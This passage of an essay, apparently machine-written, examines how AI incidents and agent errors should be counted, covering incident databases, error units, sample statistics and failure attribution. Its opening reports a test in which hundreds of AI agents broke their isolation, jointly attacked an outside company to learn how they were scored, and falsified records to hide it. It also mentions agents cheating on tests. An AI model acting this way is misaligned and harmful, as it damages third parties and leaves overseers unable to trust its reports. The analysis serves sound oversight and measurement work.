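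At least 700 runs were faulty, because the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The figure is about 1,200 if using the message board also counts as an error, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The number of separate faulty actions must be much higher.

The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but only about 2% of all agents if OpenAI launched, say, 30,000. Neither percentage is the chance that such an agent will attack another company, because most of the agents apparently never found the board, and those that did influenced each other. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed work on. The attack would be much stronger evidence about the model if all 700 agents had decided on it independently instead of joining a common project. If OpenAI had repeated the test without any way for the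 agents to communicate, there might have been no attack.

The break-in had several causes, just as several latent failures lay behind the free-flowing infusion pump. Many agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, which gave them a reason to look for a way to cheat. A shared store of software packages let them find each other. They were also willing to attack an outside company for clues about how the test was scored. Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the break-in.

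The most useful record would therefore be one incident with about 700 participating runs and at least three contributing causes. Counting each run as a separate incident would make a single week of testing look like a widespread problem, while leaving out the number of runs would make the incident look no larger than one in which a single agent misbehaved.

The legal definitions also differ on the break-in. It looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. In California, it would count only under the rule on deception, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt. Agents had tried to disguise their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. The exception for tests might not apply, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But someone would still have to judge whether the behaviour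 showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### What the totals measure

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the AI Index figures that RockCyber, a security firm, quotes. The increase of 55% doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that get recorded

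Recorded incidents rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.554. Suppose the use of AI tripled between the two years. If the share of harmful events that was recorded stayed the same, harmful events per use fell by almost half (1.554 / 3 = 0.518). If that share halved, they rose by about 4% (1.554 / 1.5 = 1.036). The recorded totals fit both cases. TIME reports that growing media coverage explains part of the rise, which would mean that the recorded share went up.

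The total also mixes different kinds of event. Annotators who classified 100 of the AI Incident Database's early incidents found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, but couldn't tell in the other 44. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that registers that draw on news stories favour novel or emotive incidents with measurable harm, and tend to miss technical ones. A false report about a backup test, for example, is unlikely to make the news.

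The OECD runs a separate monitor, in which language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the articles about an event point to different categories, the monitor uses the most common one. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles published more than four days after an event may enter the monitor as a separate event. A long court case could therefore be counted as several incidents. The same page gives the monitor's output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

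*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the monitor, reports that incidents are rising in number but stable as a share of all the AI news events the monitor detects. Because the denominator is news events, this rate shows that journalists report harm in about the same proportion of AI stories as before, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems harm their users.

To get a better denominator for one problem, Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They tried to estimate how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

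| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching entries in the AI Incident Database** | 2 | 12 |
| **Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm** | 4 million | 12 million |
| **Estimated conversations with a bad response** | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| **Share with a bad response** | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate of bad responses fell by nearly half, but the two figures count different things. A bad response is an error, while most individual cases in the database involved actual self-harm, suicide or suicidal thoughts. The 12 entries consist of six individual cases, three safety tests and three reports about many people at once. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but removing duplicates and general reports left three individual cases.

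The estimated rate also relies on OpenAI's figures for its own models. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses in "challenging" conversations and applied it to every chatbot and every conversation about suicide or self-harm, so the 60% for 2024 is an assumption. If chatbots handle easier conversations better, the true number of bad responses was lower. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium, and in their model the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell is only 59%.

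Some kinds of AI have better data on use from which to calculate incident rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of incidents with self-driving cars by the autonomous miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, it has to estimate use from how many people have bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a poor measure of how many fakes they make. For most other AI harms, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, data on use either don't exist or aren't public.

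The new laws won't fill this gap soon. From 1 January 2027, California must publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents every year, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law doesn't require developers to report how many runs their agents made, so even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show the rate per run.

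## Which unit suits AI agents whose errors rarely cause visible harm

A company that uses AI agents can calculate the rates per run that public registers lack, because its own software logs every run. It still has to decide what to count. Suppose an agent pays a firm's bills and pays one supplier twice. The firm could count any of five things:

- *Visible harm* is a loss that somebody notices and traces to the agent. The double payment counts only if a clerk or the supplier spots it.
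- *Task failure* is a run that doesn't produce the required result. If the test only checks that the supplier got the money, this run is a success.
- *Process errors* are all the faults in how the agent worked. The double payment counts even if the agent cancels it a minute later.
- *Uncorrected errors* are the process errors that neither the agent nor anybody else puts right in time.
- *Weighted errors* are errors multiplied by the harm they are likely to do, so paying $50,000 twice counts for more than paying $50 twice.

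A good unit would be easy to observe, frequent enough to measure, closely related to harm, hard to manipulate, and the same in meaning for different agents. None of the five units does well on every criterion.

### Why harm goes unseen

Clients often can't judge an agent's work, just as patients often can't judge a doctor's. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that programmers can run software to see whether it works, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. A tenant whose agent leaves a break clause out of a lease may not know that she needed one.

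She also loses nothing until she wants to move out three years later, and by then perhaps nobody will connect the loss with the agent. Other losses are too small for anyone to investigate, such as when 5,000 taxpayers each overpay by $40.

People also fix errors without telling anyone. If a clerk notices the double payment and cancels it, the firm loses ten minutes of her time and records nothing. Her manager may conclude that the agent is safe and move her to other work, after which the same errors start to cost the firm money.

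Many agents probably depend on human checks. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, a figure Anthropic treats as an upper limit. Approval becomes rarer as people gain experience. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it. But a harm rate measured while people approve every action may not hold once they stop doing so.

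### What 1,000 harmless runs prove

Suppose the firm has run its agent 1,000 times without any harm. If every run has the same probability *p* of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For 1,000 runs without harm, the upper limit is 0.3%. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 daily runs would have 30 harmful ones a day. To show that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 does harm, it would need about 300,000 runs without a harmful one.

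The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If people notice only one harmful run in ten, 1,000 runs without visible harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 3%.

### The five units compared

| Unit | Can people observe it? | Is it frequent enough? | Does it predict harm? | Is it hard to manipulate? | Can we compare agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Only some of it | Rarely | It is harm, but an unrepresentative part of it | No, a firm can stop looking | Only if people look equally hard |
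| **Task failure** | Yes, with a reliable test | Yes | Weakly | No, agents can cheat on the test | Yes, on the same tasks |
| **Process errors** | Yes, where there are written rules | Yes | Weakly | No, a firm can drop rules | Only with the same rules and judge |
| **Uncorrected errors** | Mostly | Usually | Better | Partly, though agents can hide errors | Only with the same checks |
| **Weighted errors** | The errors, but not the weights | Usually | Best, if the weights are right | No, a firm can lower the weights | Only with the same weights |

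Task failure predicts harm poorly because agents can fail safely. An agent that can't find an invoice and says so has failed, but it does less damage than one that guesses the amount. A firm that penalises every failure may end up with an agent that guesses.

A count of process errors includes many trivial ones, such as the breaches of a formatting rule that made up most of Claude's violations. It can also miss serious faults. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their checks need a written policy. The checks don't cover experts' unwritten standards, or bad reasoning that happens to lead to the right action.

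Leaving out the errors that agents correct makes the count much smaller. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. Of the 1,403 errors, the agents later corrected 725 (52%), typically within two or three steps. The published counts for the desktop tasks give these rates:

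| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors per 100 runs** | 193 | 101 | 79 |
| **Share that the agent corrected** | 46% | 66% | 61% |
| **Uncorrected errors per 100 runs** | 105 | 35 | 31 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about twice as many errors per run as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left three times as many uncorrected. Kimi made 22% fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left only about 10% fewer uncorrected.

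Agents also completed the task more often when they corrected every error. They succeeded in 60.0% of those runs, compared with 20.6% of runs in which they corrected none and 18.0% of runs in which they corrected only some. This doesn't show that the corrections caused the success, because errors may be easier to correct in tasks that are easier to finish. The figures also measure task failure rather than harm. An agent that emails a customer the wrong price and then sends the right one has corrected its error, but the customer may already have acted on the first email.

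### Two agents and a million runs

None of the unweighted counts records how bad an error could be. For example, two agents might each complete a million runs. Agent A often makes small mistakes in internal notes, while Agent B rarely makes mistakes but sometimes sends money to the wrong account when it does.

| Per million runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs with an error** | 40,000 (4%) | 2,000 (0.2%) |
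| **Share of errors that do harm** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| **Harmful errors** | 4 | 40 |
| **Loss from each** | $100 | $50,000 |
| **Expected loss** | $400 | $2,000,000 |

Agent A makes 20 times as many errors as agent B, but B's expected loss is 5,000 times as large as A's. A trial of 1,000 runs would probably mislead the buyer. A would make about 40 errors and B about two, and there is about a 96% chance that neither would cause any harm. A buyer who counted errors would choose B, and one who counted harm would see no difference.

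Weighting errors by severity gives the right answer here only if the weights can differ enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for risk, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. If all of A's errors were low and all of B's high, A would score 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 and B would score 0.002 × 1 = 0.002, so A would look five times as risky. Yet the average error costs one cent for A ($100 / 10,000) and $1,000 for B ($50,000 / 50). To match those costs, the weights would have to differ by a factor of 100,000, but on this scale they differ by a factor of at most four.

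Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Expected loss has the same weakness. An expected loss of $2 million could mean 40 losses of $50,000 or one of $2 million, and a small firm might survive the smaller losses but not the single large one. Sharma and colleagues avoid part of the problem by capping a run's total score at its lowest score on any critical test, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for a serious violation. Their method still requires someone to decide which tests are critical.

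### Where the weights come from

The weights are estimates. Suppose the firm follows up 100 of B's errors and finds that two did harm. That suggests a rate of 1 in 50, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $240,000 to $7 million. If the firm follows up 1,000 of A's errors and finds no harm, the upper limit by the rule of three is 0.3%, or 120 harmful errors and a loss of $12,000. That is still less than B's loss at the low end of its interval, so B remains the worse agent.

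The ranking is less secure if any of A's errors could cost much more than $100. If one in a million of them cost $50 million, A's expected loss would also be about $2 million. Such an error would occur about once in 25 million runs, so no ordinary trial would reveal it. Someone would have to anticipate it, and a company selling agent A has little reason to try.

Judging whether an action can be undone is easier than judging how much harm it might do. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the chance of taking at least one irreversible action grows with the length of a run. If a run has 50 actions and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 33% (1 − 0.992⁵⁰).

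The true share of runs could be quite different. Anthropic sampled separate actions and had no reliable way to group them into runs, which gives extra weight to long programming jobs with many small edits. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, some of which were probably tests with no real consequences.

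Irreversibility is a poor way to weight errors, but a useful way to decide which actions people should check first. Emails to customers can't be unsent, but most are presumably fine. A reversible action can also do damage, for example if an agent sets a price too low and the shop sells 500 items before anyone changes it back.

### Replaying a run to test preventability

Researchers can sometimes test whether an AI agent's bad outcome was preventable by restarting the run just before the suspected error, changing that one step and seeing what happens. A hospital can't do this, because it can't treat the same child twice to find out whether a blood test would have saved her kidneys.

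Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error in a failed run *decisive* if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken the correct action at that step. If a run has several such errors, they choose the earliest. They applied this definition to 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs, as in ordinary record review, without replaying the runs. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

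Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. Later studies report better results:

| | Best accuracy for the agent | Best accuracy for the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues, 184 runs** | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| **Chen and colleagues, 220 runs with full logs and replay** | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| **Zheng and colleagues, short runs (9 steps on average)** | 66.7% | 52.4% |
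| **Zheng and colleagues, long runs (29 steps on average)** | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from better logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that step accuracy was 30% when the model could read everything each agent had received, but 17% when it had little more than the agents' outputs. Replay added only three points. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Zhang and colleagues' runs. Judging by the percentages, they tested only 28 long runs, and the best model found the decisive step in 11.

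The studies define a decisive error differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to check facts lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would choose the invention, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose the failed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a test of agents that do laboratory experiments, uses the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. In a hospital, the same choice would decide whether an overdose that a pharmacist missed counts against the pharmacist or the doctor who prescribed it.

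Some runs may have no single decisive error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of Zhang and colleagues' cases and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the official step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. When Ma and colleagues edited the suspected step and let the agents continue, 18% to 28% of failed attempts succeeded in their main tests. Any one of several edits could have made the same run succeed, so there may be more than one right answer about which error was to blame.

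A rescued run may also have been lucky. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared targeted corrections with trying again. One correction at the suspected step turned 20% of 536 failed runs into successes, while methods that restarted the task up to three times rescued at most 7%. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action from the same point. If the corrected step leads to success in six of ten replays and the original step in two, only four of the six successes are due to the correction. Some corrections do damage, so *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also counts the runs that would have succeeded without intervention.

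Replay works only if researchers can restore the original situation. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the record on every check, and 68 matched when the researchers also reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time in a login code. But in four runs, the stored data differed even though the printed output and the test result were the same.

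*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that editing only an agent's log can create a state that could never have arisen. For example, if an agent deleted a file and researchers remove the deletion from its log without restoring the file, the agent continues with the file missing and no record of its deletion. Outside a simulation, researchers can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

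These studies also start from runs that failed a test. A replay can show whether a different step would have led to success, but not whether it would have prevented a harm that the test doesn't detect. Such a study would leave out the bill-paying agent's double payment because that run passed the test.

### When every copy has the same fault

Two doctors will rarely misread a child's weight in the same way on the same day, but a thousand copies of one AI model can all misread a date such as 03/04 in the same way. A single fault can therefore produce thousands of errors within hours.

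In the study by Luan and colleagues, complete restarts reproduced the original failure 68% of the time. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring, all three restarts would reproduce it in about 31% of cases (0.68³). All three actually reproduced it in 41% of cases, which suggests that some failures recur almost every time and others seldom. The researchers used one model on tasks that it nearly always failed, so the figures may not apply to agents that usually succeed.

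Repeated faults weaken the rule of three, which assumes independent runs. Suppose the firm's 1,000 harmless runs consist of 20 tasks with 50 attempts each. Statisticians can estimate how many independent runs these are worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per task and *r* is the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same task.

| Correlation between attempts at one task | Effective runs | Upper limit for the harm rate |
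|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| **0.1** | 169 | 1.8% |
| **0.5** | 39 | 7.7% |
| **1** | 20 | 15% |

Even a weak correlation raises the limit sixfold. Testing 1,000 different tasks once each would help, but it wouldn't protect the firm against a fault that appears only when a supplier changes its invoice format or the developer updates the model.

Shared faults are also easier to remove, because a developer can correct all the copies of an agent at once, while a hospital has to retrain every doctor who makes the same mistake. A firm should therefore count distinct faults as well as faulty runs. Similarly, a hospital should count a doctor's one mistake about a child's weight as well as the ten wrong doses that follow from it.

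### For and against a layered count

A firm could avoid choosing one unit by reporting several, each with its own denominator. An invented monthly report on the bill-paying agent might look like this:

| What the firm counts | Number | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| **Task failures** | 6,000 | 200,000 runs, all tested automatically |
| **Process errors** | 90 | 1,000 random runs that staff read in full |
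| **Uncorrected errors** | 30 | The same 1,000 runs |
| **Uncorrected errors that could cost over $10,000** | 2 | The same 1,000 runs |
| **Harm that somebody reported** | 3 | 200,000 runs |
| **Harm that auditors found three months later** | 1 | 500 random runs |

The rows are most useful when compared. Reported harm comes to 1.5 cases per 100,000 runs, while the audit's estimate is 200. That estimate is weak because it rests on one case in 500 runs, and its 95% interval is about 5 to 1,100 per 100,000. But even the lower end is more than three times the reported rate, so the firm would learn that it misses most of the harm its agent does.

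Using several counts also makes manipulation easier to detect. If the firm drops half its rules, process errors will fall but audited harm won't. If process errors stay the same while uncorrected errors rise, either the agent or the people checking it have become worse at catching mistakes.

The main practical objection is the staff time required. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed 27 minutes per run, and at that rate reading 1,000 runs a month would take about 450 hours. Using an AI judge would take far less staff time, but staff would still have to read some of the runs it cleared.

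Reporting more figures also gives a firm more chances to publicise a flattering one, as happened in the announcement of the Nairobi trial. A customer choosing between agents A and B must still combine the figures into one decision. If the report gives no weights, customers will apply their own, perhaps without noticing. It is better to publish the weights with the counts, so that a customer who thinks a $50,000 error is more likely than the seller assumes can redo the calculation.

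A firm can limit selective reporting by announcing in advance which figure it will use for each decision. It might stop using the agent if more than 3 in 1,000 runs contain an uncorrected error that could cost over $10,000, however many tasks the agent completes. If a firm can keep only one count, the count of uncorrected errors that could be this costly is the best choice. It covers errors that people can find in the log before anyone is hurt, and it leaves out most trivial ones. It requires a rough judgement of severity, but not a dollar estimate for every mistake. For an agent as good as B, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about two errors of any kind, so the firm would have to read many more runs or concentrate on those in which the agent did something irreversible.
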